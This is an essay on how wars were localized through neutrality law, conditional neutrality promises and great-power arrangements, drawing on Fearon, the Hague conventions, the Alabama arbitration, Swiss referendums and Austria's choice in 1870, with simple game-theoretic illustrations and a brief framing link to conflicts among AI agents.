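# How wars were kept local: neutrality, buffer states, great-power concerts and tacit limits, and their counterparts among AI agents

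## How a war between two sides draws in others

A local war stays between the states that began it or inside the territory where it began, and to localize a war is to keep it that way. Governments have tried to localize wars by declaring themselves neutral, promising to uphold the neutrality of weaker states, leaving buffer states and demilitarized zones between rivals, and consulting in small groups of great powers such as the Concert of Europe. In Korea and Vietnam, they also observed limits on the fighting that they had never explicitly agreed to. Each of these practices is a possible firebreak, meaning any rule, zone, forum or recognized line that makes a war less likely to spread.

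*War expansion and war outcome* (Gartner and Siverson, 1996) starts from the observation that most wars never grow beyond the first two participants. It is harder to tell how much neutrality, buffer states, great-power concerts and tacit limits contribute to this, because many wars give other states little reason to join. A similar question arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions with tools. When two agents, or the people, companies and governments behind them, come into conflict, other agents may be able to join, and what restrained the great powers might not restrain them.

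### War as a failed bargain

Both governments in a war would have done better to agree beforehand on the division of territory or power it ends with, because they would have avoided the losses from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds its account of war on the puzzle of why they fight anyway. In its example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead choose war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win with probability p, and the two sides' costs of fighting, as shares of the prize, are a and b. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will let A have any share below p + b. These limits are a + b apart, so some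 split is better than war for both sides whenever fighting costs anything. Fearon assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that the prize can be divided, and he thinks neither assumption is especially strong.

Governments can still miss the gap, and Fearon emphasizes two reasons. One is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have good reason to bluff. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluster whatever it meant to do. The German chancellor avoided asking Britain plainly where it would stand because he did not want to reveal how far Germany was backing Austria. Russia and Britain were outsiders to the quarrel between Austria and Serbia, so Berlin was misjudging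 who would join. A warning is credible only if it involves something a bluffing government would hesitate to do, such as mobilizing, and such steps themselves raise the risk of war.

The other reason is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Both sides would like to rely on a promise, but nobody believes it because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A rising state would gladly promise not to demand concessions from its neighbour once it has grown stronger, if the promise secured peace now. But both know that it will be able to demand them. The declining neighbour may therefore attack at once, even though the two agree exactly on who is stronger. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it would later have to accept more than a later attack.

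### Why outsiders join

Shirkey's *Which Wars Spread?* treats an outsider's entry as another breakdown of peace, this time between the outsider and one of the belligerents. Some states join to save an ally, while others want a route, a resource or territory. In the Second World War, Germany rewarded Hungary and other joiners with land. Aydin's *Choosing Sides* finds that states with important trade interests in a belligerent tend to join on its side to protect them. Other states fear the likely winner and would rather fight now than live beside a much stronger neighbour. Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* combines several of these motives in a formal model. The third party in the model cares which side wins and whether it has backed the winner. This party also gains or loses for as long as the fighting lasts, depending on whether the war is profitable or a burden to it.

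Shirkey argues that wars caused by commitment problems are the most likely to spread, because a state that cannot trust its enemy to keep any future bargain tries to cripple it permanently. Such aims threaten the wider balance of power, create spoils to hand out, and prolong wars. He tests this on a standard dataset of wars between states, using shifts in the belligerents' relative power before the war as the sign of a commitment problem, and the results support him. Such shifts are only a rough proxy, however, and Shirkey lists exceptions. The Iran–Iraq War stayed between two states even though a commitment problem caused it, and the Gulf War of 1990–91 drew in many other states even though it had a different cause.

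His data also give some indication of how much time there is to stop a war from spreading. Of 99 military interventions in the dataset, 27 came in the first 30 days of a war. The other 72 joiners had a month or more to watch the fighting and one another.

That second kind of watching matters because an outsider may join a war for fear that a rival will do so first. Yoshinobu Yamamoto and Stuart Bremer reported in 1980 that a great power is more likely to enter a war if other great powers have entered, and less likely if they have stayed out. Corbetta and Dixon (2005), in *Danger Beyond Dyads*, loosely repeated the analysis on disputes from 1946 to 2001 and found strong support for this pattern. The correlation might arise because powers entering the same war were all responding to the same threat. But if even part of it reflects powers reacting to one another, a practice that keeps one outsider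 out of a war will also help keep out the next.

### A game between two outsiders

A small game shows how this works. It is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers describe no actual war. Two outsiders each choose whether to stay out or enter, without knowing what the other will do. Each one's payoffs are:

| Own choice | The other stays out | The other enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | 3 | 0 |
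| Enter | 2 | 1 |

Two outsiders do best, with a payoff of 3 each, if both stay out of the war. An outsider gets 0, the worst result, if it stays out while the other enters and shapes the outcome alone. It gets 2 if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. If it puts the chance that the other stays out at q, staying out is worth 3q on average and entering is worth 2q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + q. Staying out is therefore better when q is above 1/2. An outsider that would prefer both to stay out will still join the war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to enter.

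The preferences are ordered as in the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to states. Hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing, so each stays only if he expects the others to stay.

Mutual restraint in this game is self-enforcing. It needs no higher authority because an outsider that enters while the other stays out lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, uses self-enforcement in this sense to explain the Concert of Europe. But mutual entry is also self-enforcing, since an outsider that withdraws alone drops from 1 to 0. Which outcome occurs depends on what the two outsiders expect of each other.

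Jervis lists three kinds of change that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a change in these numbers. Suppose entering now carries a penalty of 0.5, roughly what great powers tried to arrange when they guaranteed a small state's neutrality. Entering is then worth 0.5 + q, and staying out is better once q is above 1/4, so an outsider can prefer to stay out even if it thinks the other is considerably more likely to enter than not.

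An outsider also needs less confidence that the other will stay out if being left behind does it less harm. If staying out alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0, staying out is worth 3q + 0.5(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other stays out, and the q it needs falls to 1/3. Jervis gives the example of a proposal from Rhodesia in the 1970s to guarantee whites who left the country fair payment for their property. He argued that the guarantee might lead more of them to stay, because nobody would need to hurry out ahead of the rest. A state that can survive being left behind can also wait to see what the other does before it moves.

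If consultation, the Concert's method, works, it does so by raising q. The payoffs and the threshold of 1/2 stay the same.

The penalty lowers the bar further than a cushion of the same size because an entrant incurs the penalty whatever the other does, while the cushion matters only if the other enters. With both in place, staying out is better at any q above zero. But somebody must be willing to inflict the penalty when the time comes, and a promise to do so can itself be a commitment problem.

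Fearon is optimistic about what talk can achieve in games of this shape. Writing about two states that might attack each other, he finds it farfetched that a small number of governments would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were really their only difficulty. The payoffs here give reason for some caution, because each outsider gains if the other stays out, whatever it intends to do itself. The other's restraint raises its payoff from 0 to 3 if it stays out, and from 1 to 2 if it enters. It would therefore promise restraint in either case, so a bare promise is weak evidence of its plans.

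An outsider also cannot be sure that its rival has these payoffs. If the reward for entering alone rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Entering is then worth 1 + 3q and staying out is worth 3q, so entering is better by 1 whatever the chance q that the rival stays out. In a single round, reassurance cannot change that, but a penalty of more than 1 for entering would. Consultation should therefore be enough among powers that only fear one another, but a power that wants something from the war has to face a penalty. Governments often do not know which sort of power they are dealing with.

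### Four tests for a firebreak

A practice can change an outsider's decision only by changing the payoffs or the expectations. That suggests four questions to ask about every practice.

1. Is the line recognizable? Two outsiders cannot hold each other to a limit that each draws in a different place. The best lines are focal points, options so conspicuous that each side expects the other to settle on them. An old frontier or a river will usually serve better than a distance that somebody measured on a map.
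2. Can others see a crossing? If they cannot, no penalty will follow, and an outsider that would have waited for proof that its rival had moved may go in on suspicion.
3. Does someone lose by crossing? Slantchev sets two conditions for a credible threat: carrying it out must be in the interest of the state that makes it, and it must hurt the target enough. A guarantee from a distant power with nothing at stake fails on the first condition, and an angry note from a weak neighbour fails on the second.
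4. Do the outsiders expect one another to respect it? A line that everyone can see, with a real cost attached, may still give way if each thinks the other is about to cross.

Expectations can be wrong even when nobody bluffs. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, in which only Britain built a line, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the case in which neither built, which would have saved both countries money. An outsider that reasons this way sets q to zero before any diplomacy takes place.

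### The problem of proof

A war may have stayed small because no other state wanted to join, in which case the treaty or zone around it did nothing to contain it. Gartner and Siverson give a reason to think this is common. They argue that attackers choose victims that they expect nobody to help and that they can beat alone. If so, attackers should win most often in wars of one against one and least often when the victim gets help. War outcomes from 1816 to 1975 fit both predictions. The second would probably hold even if attackers didn't choose victims this way, since a state with allies is harder to beat. The first is stronger evidence for the argument, because one would otherwise expect attackers with partners to win most often.

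On this view, a long list of local wars is not evidence that firebreaks work. A firebreak may also be what leads an attacker to believe that nobody will help its victim. If the neighbours have already pledged neutrality, for example, the attacker can see that the victim is alone. The same practice could then help keep a war local after making it easier to start.

Corbetta and Dixon point out that most datasets record only military interventions, so an outsider that took tentative steps and then held back looks the same as one that never cared. Their wider count covers 314 pairs of states that had at least one militarized dispute after 1945. It contains 1,809 occasions on which a third party took sides, about 71 percent of them diplomatic and 23 percent military. Outsiders therefore often take sides without fighting, but the count alone does not show why any particular outsider went no further.

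Slantchev faces the same difficulty in studying the Concert. Successful deterrence rests on beliefs about actions that nobody takes, so historians have to look for traces of those beliefs. He expects to find dissatisfied states making small probes and retreating when others show they will resist. He also looks for letters and memoirs in which leaders worry about a coalition forming against them, though he warns that such statements are often self-serving. He thinks the strongest evidence is a state giving up a challenge it would have made without the threat, because it foresaw the consequences.

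For a firebreak, the equivalent is a case in which an outsider had a motive to join the war and the forces to do it, its leaders considered entering, and they held back because of the line rather than because they expected heavy losses or thought the war was already lost. Few records are detailed enough to show all this. Failures are easier to judge. If an outsider crossed a line openly and suffered no consequences, the line had probably not been restraining anyone.

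## Declared neutrality and the rules that made it workable

A neutral state stays out of a given war and applies the same rules to both sides. Its government usually proclaims this legal status once the fighting has started, as Britain did on 13 May 1861, a month into the American Civil War. The proclamation covers only that war, and the same government may be an ally or an enemy in the next one.

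Several other positions resemble neutrality. Non-alignment is a refusal in peacetime to join either of two rival blocs, as India and Yugoslavia refused during the Cold War. It carries no duties towards belligerents, so a non-aligned state may arm one side as soon as a war begins. A non-belligerent state helps one side without fighting. Italy, then Germany's ally, called itself non-belligerent from September 1939 until it entered the war in June 1940. The historian Maartje Abbenhuis, in *An Age of Neutrals*, uses the term more loosely, for any way of staying out of a war. Permanent neutrality commits a state to being neutral in every future war, so the state has to avoid alliances in peacetime too. Switzerland has had this status since 1815.

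A belligerent can plan around a neutral state more easily than around a non-aligned or non-belligerent one, because it knows in advance what the neutral is allowed to do for its enemy. Most of that knowledge came from three treaties, one signed in 1856 and two in 1907.

### Rules for ships, borders and ports

Neutral merchants go on trading in wartime, and belligerents try to stop whatever trade helps the enemy. During the Crimean War, Britain and France agreed to spare enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships. The powers that ended the war adopted permanent rules on 16 April 1856 in the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856* traces these rules to the wartime arrangement. The powers explained in the preamble that uncertainty about the law caused disputes between neutrals and belligerents that could lead to conflict.

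The signatories abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchantmen. Privateers lived off their captures, so they had an incentive to treat a doubtful neutral cargo as an enemy one. The signatories also agreed that navies would not take enemy goods from neutral ships or neutral goods from enemy ships, unless the goods were contraband. A boarding officer now had to look for war goods and could ignore who owned the rest, and neutral merchants had fewer losses to bring to their governments. A blockade would bind neutrals only if the blockading force was strong enough to close the coast, so a belligerent could no longer merely declare a coast closed and then seize neutral ships bound for it.

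On land, a strong reason to invade a neutral country is the fear that the enemy will get there first. Two belligerents with a neutral between them are much like the two outsiders in the earlier game, since each may leave the country alone if it is confident that the other will. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), signed at The Hague, makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids belligerents to move troops, munitions or supplies across it. The neutral must also stop such movements, which gives each belligerent some assurance about the other. Resistance by the neutral, even by force, does not count as a hostile act. Without that provision, a government that fired on trespassing troops might be treated as having joined the war on the other side.

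If a beaten army could flee into a neutral country, rest there and return to the war, its pursuers would have good reason to follow it in. Convention V therefore requires the neutral to intern such troops, at a distance from the fighting if possible, and entitles it to recover the expense when peace comes. Switzerland had done this before the treaty existed. In February 1871 it disarmed and interned about 87,000 French soldiers who had crossed its frontier to escape the German army. Because these soldiers were out of the war, the Germans had no need to pursue them.

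The *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers*, which deals with naval war, forbids a neutral state from supplying a belligerent with warships, ammunition or any other war material. But both conventions allow private firms in the neutral country to sell the same things. If they did not, a neutral government would have to police its entire export trade, and every shipment it missed would give a belligerent a grievance against it. Instead, the buyer's enemy can try to capture the cargo at sea as contraband, and any loss falls on the merchant. A government that does restrict private sales must apply the same restrictions to both sides. Equal treatment still favors a side that controls the sea, because only that side can collect what it buys.

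A neutral harbour where enemy warships refit is a tempting target. Unless the neutral's own law sets other limits, Convention XIII lets a belligerent warship stay 24 hours and allows each side no more than three warships in a port at once. The ship may make itself seaworthy but may not add to its fighting strength. It can normally take on only enough fuel to reach the nearest port at home, and then cannot refuel in that neutral's ports for three months. If it refuses to leave on time, the neutral may disable it for the rest of the war and detain the crew. The 24-hour figure is arbitrary, but it works well as a focal point because the harbour master and both navies can easily check it.

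When warships of both sides are in the same neutral port, they must leave at least 24 hours apart, which keeps them from starting a battle at the harbour mouth. A warship must also wait 24 hours after an enemy merchant ship has sailed. In December 1939, when the damaged German warship *Admiral Graf Spee* was at Montevideo, British officials used this rule to delay it while reinforcements approached, by arranging for British merchant ships to leave. Uruguay had allowed the warship 72 hours for repairs, and its captain scuttled it when the time was up. Both sides manoeuvred within the rules, and the episode did not draw Uruguay into the war, which it joined only in 1945.

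Both Hague conventions had a serious legal weakness, because they apply only if every belligerent in the war is a party. Refworld's short commentary on the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) names Britain and Italy among the states that did not ratify. So once Britain entered the First World War, neither convention formally bound anyone in it. But states could still invoke much of the conventions' content, which was already customary law.

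### The *Alabama* claims

The best-known breach of neutrality in this period involved a ship under construction in Liverpool in 1862. Britain had declared itself neutral, and American diplomats warned its government that the ship was meant for the Confederacy. The government ordered the ship detained too late, and it sailed to the Azores, where two vessels sent from Britain supplied its guns. As the *Alabama*, it reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American ships. The United States held Britain responsible, and Britain eventually paid compensation.

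In the Treaty of Washington of 8 May 1871, the two governments agreed to submit the claims to five arbitrators, from the United States, Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Brazil. The treaty also set the rules for judging the claims. A neutral had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out a warship in its territory for use against a state it was at peace with, and it could not let belligerents use its ports as bases. Britain denied that these rules had been law in 1862 but accepted them for this case.

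*The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)* goes through the evidence ship by ship. All five arbitrators found Britain at fault over the *Alabama*. They rejected the defence that British law gave the government too little power to act, and held that the greater the danger a neutral's negligence creates for a belligerent, the more care the neutral should take. Britain lost by four votes to one over the *Florida*. Over the *Shenandoah* it lost by three to two, and only for the period after the ship had secretly enlisted men in Melbourne. The arbitrators cleared Britain over several other cruisers.

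The United States had asked for $24 million, according to Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration*. On 14 September 1872 the tribunal awarded it $15.5 million in gold. In March 1873 the prime minister, William Gladstone, told the House of Commons that this came to £3.2 million, according to Hansard. The arbitrators refused to compensate the United States for the cost of hunting the cruisers, or for earnings that shipowners might have made later. They also declared every claim finally settled, including any that nobody had presented. The British arbitrator refused to sign, but Britain paid on time, in United States bonds.

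Arbitration turned an open-ended grievance into a sum of money that could be paid once. It also made carelessness expensive for a neutral, which met the third of the four tests for a firebreak, that somebody must lose by crossing the line. It is less clear that arbitration prevented a war. The Civil War had been over for six years when the two governments signed the treaty, and neither seems to have been close to attacking the other. Britain also had reason to want a strict rule, since American shipyards might build cruisers for its enemies in a later war. The case is therefore good evidence that payment can settle a dispute between governments that would rather not fight, but it provides little evidence about a government that is looking for a reason to fight.

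Convention XIII repeats the shipyard rule but replaces "due diligence" with a duty to use the means at the neutral's disposal. This is probably easier on small states, because they are judged by what they are able to do, whereas the Geneva tribunal had judged Britain's effort by the risk to the United States.

### Was neutrality for the weak?

Abbenhuis argues that great and small powers alike used and promoted neutrality between 1815 and 1914. In her account, it helped sustain the balance that kept the great powers from fighting one another, and it protected Britain's empire and the growth of free trade. The United States, which was not a weak state by 1900, avowed neutrality in world affairs for most of its first century and a half. Many histories written after 1945 present neutrals as small, passive countries that hoped to escape the war. Machiavelli took a similar view when he warned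 princes that a neutral falls prey to the winner and can expect no shelter from the loser. Abbenhuis argues that the postwar histories project the experience of the two world wars back onto the century before them.

The wars of the period support her account of who used neutrality. Britain, France and Russia all stayed neutral when Prussia fought Austria in 1866, and Britain, Russia and Austria-Hungary did so when Prussia and its German allies fought France in 1870. The historian Samuël Kruizinga similarly writes in *Neutrality* (2016), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that states chose neutrality to avoid costly and unnecessary wars, and that it limited the scale and scope of the wars that did occur.

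It is harder to show that the legal status itself limited wars. A power with no wish to fight in 1866 could have stayed at home without a law of neutrality. The rules probably helped by making staying out more attractive. Suppose, in the earlier game between two outsiders, that protected trade adds 0.5 to an outsider's payoff whenever it stays out. Staying out is then worth 3q + 0.5, where q is the chance that the other outsider also stays out, and entering is still worth 1 + q. Staying out is now the better choice when q is above 1/4, whereas before q had to be above 1/2. The rules also gave other governments a standard for checking a neutral's conduct. If a declared neutral let troops through or armed one side, its rivals had early evidence that its position was changing.

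A country that declares neutrality does not promise to remain neutral. Italy declared itself neutral in August 1914 and entered the war in May 1915. The Hague conventions did not forbid this change, so outsiders could learn little from the declaration about what Italy would do the following year.

### Why it gave way after 1914

Germany invaded neutral Belgium in the first days of the war. Neutral rights at sea eroded more slowly. The trouble began because the Paris rules protected most cargoes but not contraband, and did not define contraband. In 1909 the naval powers drew up the London Declaration, which listed contraband goods and confined a blockade to the enemy's own ports and coasts (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), but it never came into force.

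Britain patrolled the exits from the North Sea, far from the German coast, and stopped neutral ships bound for Dutch and Scandinavian ports in case their cargoes went on to Germany. It also kept adding to its list of contraband. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and set submarines to attack merchant ships there, although a submarine could not easily search a ship or take its crew to safety. In March Britain announced in reprisal that it would stop all goods going to or coming from Germany. From February 1917 German submarines sank neutral ships without warning in large areas of sea, and in April the United States entered the war. Reviewing a book on the Paris rules, The Spectator (1919) wrote that everything in the war had depended on keeping sea routes open to British commerce and closed to the enemy's.

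The length of the war made this worse. Armies can fight a short war largely from stocks, but a long one depends on food, raw materials and credit, so a neutral's trade becomes more valuable to the enemy each month. A belligerent therefore gains more by cutting that trade off, while the risk that usually deters it, that the neutral will join the other side, need not grow. In the game, the neutral loses its 0.5 from trade and the q it needs goes back up to 1/2. If sinkings and seizures then leave it 0.5 worse off than if it had not traded at all, it needs a q above 3/4. A long war also gives outsiders more time to negotiate a price for joining, as Italy, Bulgaria and Romania all did.

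Kruizinga puts more weight on what the belligerents were fighting for. Before 1914 the great powers valued neutrality because it helped keep the international system stable. Once both alliances claimed to be fighting to change the world for the better, they tolerated a neutral only if it was useful to them. Dutch neutrality survived partly because neither Britain nor Germany wanted a new front close to its own population centres. Elsewhere, belligerents refrained from attacking a neutral because they needed its trade or feared it would join the enemy.

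Most of the states that declared neutrality in 1914 had taken sides by the end of the war, formally or informally. Kruizinga counts Norway, Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Spain as still neutral in Europe on 11 November 1918, and Mexico, Chile and Argentina in Latin America. He concludes that neutrality lasted only where both the neutral's own people and the belligerents thought they gained from it. If he is right, neutrality depended mostly on a balance of interests that the law did not create. The countries that stayed neutral did so even though the war hurt them badly. Norway, for example, lost about 2,000 sailors on merchant ships. The rules may have helped by giving its government a recognized position to fall back on, but Norway's dependence on British trade and fear of Germany would have been reasons for much the same policy without them.

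### May a neutral arm the victim?

The Hague rules of 1907 take no account of who started a war. A neutral state may not send arms to either side, even if one has plainly attacked the other. Hugo Grotius had taken a different view in 1625, writing that those who stay out of a war should do nothing to strengthen the side with the wicked cause. His position became easier to defend after the United Nations Charter outlawed the use of force between states in 1945, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Some lawyers now argue for qualified neutrality, under which a state may help the victim of aggression without becoming a party to the war. The American attorney general, Robert Jackson, had justified aid to Britain on similar grounds in 1941.

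Strict equality tends to favour an attacker who has stockpiled weapons. It may also encourage the attack, if Gartner and Siverson are right that attackers choose victims they expect nobody to help. Qualified neutrality is difficult because both belligerents usually claim to be the victim. If each outsider decides for itself who is guilty, outsiders may arm opposite sides, and the attacker may treat the suppliers as enemies. The lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht observed in 1936 that more collective security means less neutrality.

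In 2023 a committee of the Swiss parliament looked for a way around this. *Nem járult hozzá az Ukrajnába irányuló közvetett fegyverexporthoz a svájci parlament* (hirado.hu, 2023) reported that the committee considered letting other countries pass on Swiss arms if the Security Council, or two thirds of the General Assembly, had identified the aggressor or found a breach of international law. Such a vote would have given every country the same public test for when Swiss arms could be passed on. Russia can veto a Security Council resolution, but the General Assembly had condemned its invasion of Ukraine in March 2022 by 141 votes to 5.

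On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to write a stricter neutrality into the constitution. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, it would have banned sanctions on belligerents, except those of the United Nations and measures against evasion, and would have ruled out cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum* reported that 70.15 percent voted no, with a majority in every canton. Switzerland can therefore keep the European Union sanctions on Russia that it has largely adopted since 2022. Supporters of the initiative thought these sanctions breached neutrality. Moscow agreed and urged a yes vote, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. The Hague conventions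 do not prohibit economic sanctions, but neutrality protects a country less if a belligerent no longer believes that the country is neutral.

On 29 November, 54.3 percent of Swiss voters backed relaxing the rules on arms exports. The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules* reported that Switzerland may now supply 36 named partner countries even during an international conflict, provided this gives them no military advantage. Ukraine is not among them. According to cash.ch's *Stimmvolk sagt Ja zu neuen Waffenexportregeln*, exports to Ukraine remain banned because neutrality law requires equal treatment of belligerents. Convention V would let Swiss firms sell to both sides, but a government that bars sales to Russia must also bar sales to Ukraine.

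Buyers of Swiss weapons also no longer always have to promise not to pass them on, although the government can still demand this on grounds of neutrality or security. Reports disagree about what this means for Ukraine. Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports* stated that indirect deliveries remain prohibited. But The Insider's *В Швейцарии на референдуме поддержали смягчение ограничений на экспорт оружия*, citing the Swiss economics ministry's export authority, reported that a buyer who has made no such promise will be able to pass the weapons on. Promises made under the old rules still hold, so Denmark, which asked in 2022 to give Ukraine 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles and was refused, would presumably still need Swiss consent.

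## Promises to stay neutral as long as others do

Conditional neutrality is a promise to stay out of a war for as long as other outsiders do. An ordinary declaration of neutrality gives those outsiders little indication of what the neutral state will do if one of them joins. In the strongest form of the conditional promise, the state adds that it will fight whichever outsider joins first, so an outsider that wants to help one side must expect its entry to bring in another power on the opposing side.

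Suppose the second outsider in the entry game promises to do whatever the first does. If the first believes this, it can't expect to enter alone, so it chooses between a payoff of 3 (both stay out) and 1 (both enter). Even a doubtful promise can be enough to keep it out. Suppose it thinks the promise is genuine with probability c, and otherwise expects the second outsider to enter regardless. Entering is then worth 1, because the second outsider will enter too. Staying out is worth 3c, because the first gets nothing if the second enters alone, so staying out is better if c is above 1/3.

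The promise also works on an outsider that reassurance cannot keep out because entering alone is worth 4 to it. By staying out, this outsider gains 2 if the promise is genuine (3 instead of 1) and loses 1 if it is empty. It therefore stays out if 2c > 1 − c, which again means c > 1/3. The real threshold is probably lower, because the second power enters on the opposite side, which may leave the first with less than 1.

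This assumes that the second outsider can see the first one enter and react before the war is decided, and that it wants to react. In the game it does, because it gets 1 for following and 0 for being left behind, but a power with little at stake might prefer to stay out. The rule is simple enough to write into a computer program, whereas a government has to persuade others that it would go to war.

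### Austria's choice in 1870

When France went to war with Prussia in July 1870, Austria-Hungary had a strong motive to join in against Prussia, which had defeated it in 1866 and shut it out of German affairs. On 18 July, Emperor Franz Joseph and his ministers discussed what to do. The minutes are in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 18. Juli 1870*. The chancellor, Count Beust, assumed that Russia had agreed with Prussia to stay neutral for the moment and to step in if Prussia was losing. The Hungarian prime minister, Count Andrássy, wanted to tell anyone who asked that Austria would keep out as long as Prussia fought alone. If Russia intervened, he said, Austria would have no choice. Austria declared its neutrality two days later.

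The Russian tsar, Alexander II, had made almost the same promise in reverse. Medyakov (2022), in *A moral barrier to Prussian violence*, reconstructs it from Russian, Austrian and German archives. In June 1870 the tsar promised the Prussian king that if Austria moved against Prussia, he would deploy 300,000 men and occupy Galicia, Austria's Polish province. On 20 July he let France know that if Austria moved, Russia would too. Three days later he told the Austrian envoy, Count Chotek, that he would send troops to the frontier as soon as Austria took up an armed and threatening position. He also gave his word that nobody would attack Austria while it stayed neutral and did not mass its forces, and he vouched for the Prussian king on this.

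Each empire had made its neutrality depend on the other's, so a false alarm could have drawn both into the war. The tsar's wording made a false alarm more likely, because nobody could say how many horses or reservists made a position threatening. Beust complained that Russian neutrality was very elastic. Newspapers added to the uncertainty. The Spectator wrote on 30 July that Russian troops were gathering in Poland and that the Imperial Guard, 60,000 strong, was moving towards the Prussian frontier. Austria did begin to arm, but Russia tolerated it. In instructions dated 13 August for a new envoy to Vienna, Russia promised to hold still if Austria neither moved nor armed excessively.

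Historians disagree about whether Russia kept Austria out of the war. Beust told the French at the time that Russia would act at once if Austria took up arms, and the Prussian envoy in St Petersburg considered Russia's attitude the main reason for Austrian neutrality. But Beust's memoirs deny that it was decisive, and some historians agree with him. Medyakov writes that Russia had a special place in Austria's military plans, but he also shows that Austria was arming for a long war that it hoped to enter near the end. Beust wrote that in four or five months the season would protect Austria from Russian troops, and it might then be able to take a different position. He apparently disregarded Archduke Albrecht, who had told the July council that the Russian army was equipped for winter and would be stuck only in the spring mud.

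The tsar's warning to Chotek cannot have caused Austria's declaration of neutrality, because it came three days later. This counts against the simplest version of the Russian explanation. The ministers had guessed at a Russian promise before the declaration, but they did not all draw the same conclusion from it. Count Potocki, the prime minister of the Austrian half of the empire, argued that Austria would have to arm because Russia would seize Galicia as soon as Prussia was in trouble.

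Austria also could not have fought in July. Franz Joseph told the council that the army would need six weeks to prepare. Albrecht thought it would need at least 40 days, partly because the artillery had only a quarter of the horses accustomed to gunfire that it needed. He expected the French to reach the Saxon border by the end of August and the decisive battle to take place in early September. Instead the Germans won at Wörth on 6 August and at Gravelotte on 18 August, and captured Napoleon III at Sedan on 2 September. If Austria had begun to mobilize on the day the council met, Albrecht's 40 days would have ended on 27 August, less than a week before Sedan. Four or five months later the war was still going on, but France had lost its professional armies and there was little left for Austria to join.

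Opinion at home was another obstacle. The south German states had sided with Prussia, and many of the emperor's German-speaking subjects sympathized with them. Beust mentioned these subjects as well as Russia when he defended his policy to the council on 22 August, and added that Prussia would have attacked first if Austria had started massing troops. By then he had every reason to present neutrality as the only possible course. The Russian threat was probably one of several sufficient reasons for staying out in July. It might have mattered more if the French had held on and Austria had finished arming.

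Denmark and Italy stayed out without any comparable threat from Russia. Denmark had lost Schleswig and Holstein to Prussia and Austria in 1864, and Beust thought it would probably join France. The Danes waited for a French force to land in the Baltic, but after its defeats in August, France needed its troops at home. Italy was short of money and wanted Rome, where a French garrison protected the pope. Talks on an alliance between France, Austria and Italy had broken down in 1869 because Napoleon would not give way over the city. He withdrew the garrison in August 1870 to strengthen his army, and Italy, still neutral, took Rome on 20 September, after he had fallen from power.

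### Eight days' notice

In August 1870 Britain and Italy agreed on a weaker promise, and Russia soon joined them. Members of this League of Neutrals exchanged notes promising not to give up their neutrality without first telling the others. They did not promise to stay out of the war or to fight anyone who entered it. Jay, the American minister in Vienna, reported in *Mr. Jay to Mr. Fish* that a departing member also had to state its reasons. A Swiss diplomat there put the notice period at eight days, in a report printed in Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (1985).

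Advance notice can help outsiders that fear only one another. If each is sure it will be told before the other enters the war, neither has to enter early as a precaution. But eight days' notice would have helped Austria little, because it needed 40 days to get an army ready.

The Swiss diplomat thought the League would have made sense four weeks earlier. By 20 August, when he was writing, the Germans had won so much that no neutral wanted to join France, and Prussia needed no help. The Italian chargé d'affaires in Vienna called the arrangement a humbug. Austria was the neutral with the strongest motive to fight, but Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, had resisted inviting it because he distrusted Beust.

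The Austrian ministers also had a low opinion of the arrangement. According to the minutes in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 22. August 1870*, Beust said that it did not mean much because it was so vague and was neither a treaty nor even a protocol. He still wanted to join, because a refusal would make the others suspicious. Membership was therefore weak evidence of peaceful intentions, since a government planning to fight would also want to avoid suspicion. Andrássy saw no practical value in a promise between states that were already neutral, but he thought Italy wanted it as protection against French demands for help. This may have been its most useful function, since an Italian minister could tell Paris that he had commitments to London.

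Britain made a much firmer conditional promise about Belgium that August. In a treaty with Prussia, printed in The London Gazette, Britain promised to help defend Belgian neutrality if French armies violated it. It signed a matching treaty with France.

### The Anglo-Japanese alliance

After Japan defeated China in 1895, Russia, France and Germany jointly demanded that it hand back the Liaodong Peninsula in southern Manchuria. Japan could not fight all three, so it complied. The alliance it signed with Britain on 30 January 1902 was meant to stop Russia from bringing partners again. If either ally went to war with one power to defend its interests in China or Korea, the other would stay strictly neutral and try to keep other powers out. If another power joined the war against that ally, its partner would fight alongside it. The two governments published the treaty within weeks, so France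 and Germany knew that joining Russia in a war against Japan would mean fighting Britain too. Alexander's promise to Prussia, by contrast, had been secret, so the Austrians had to guess at it in 1870.

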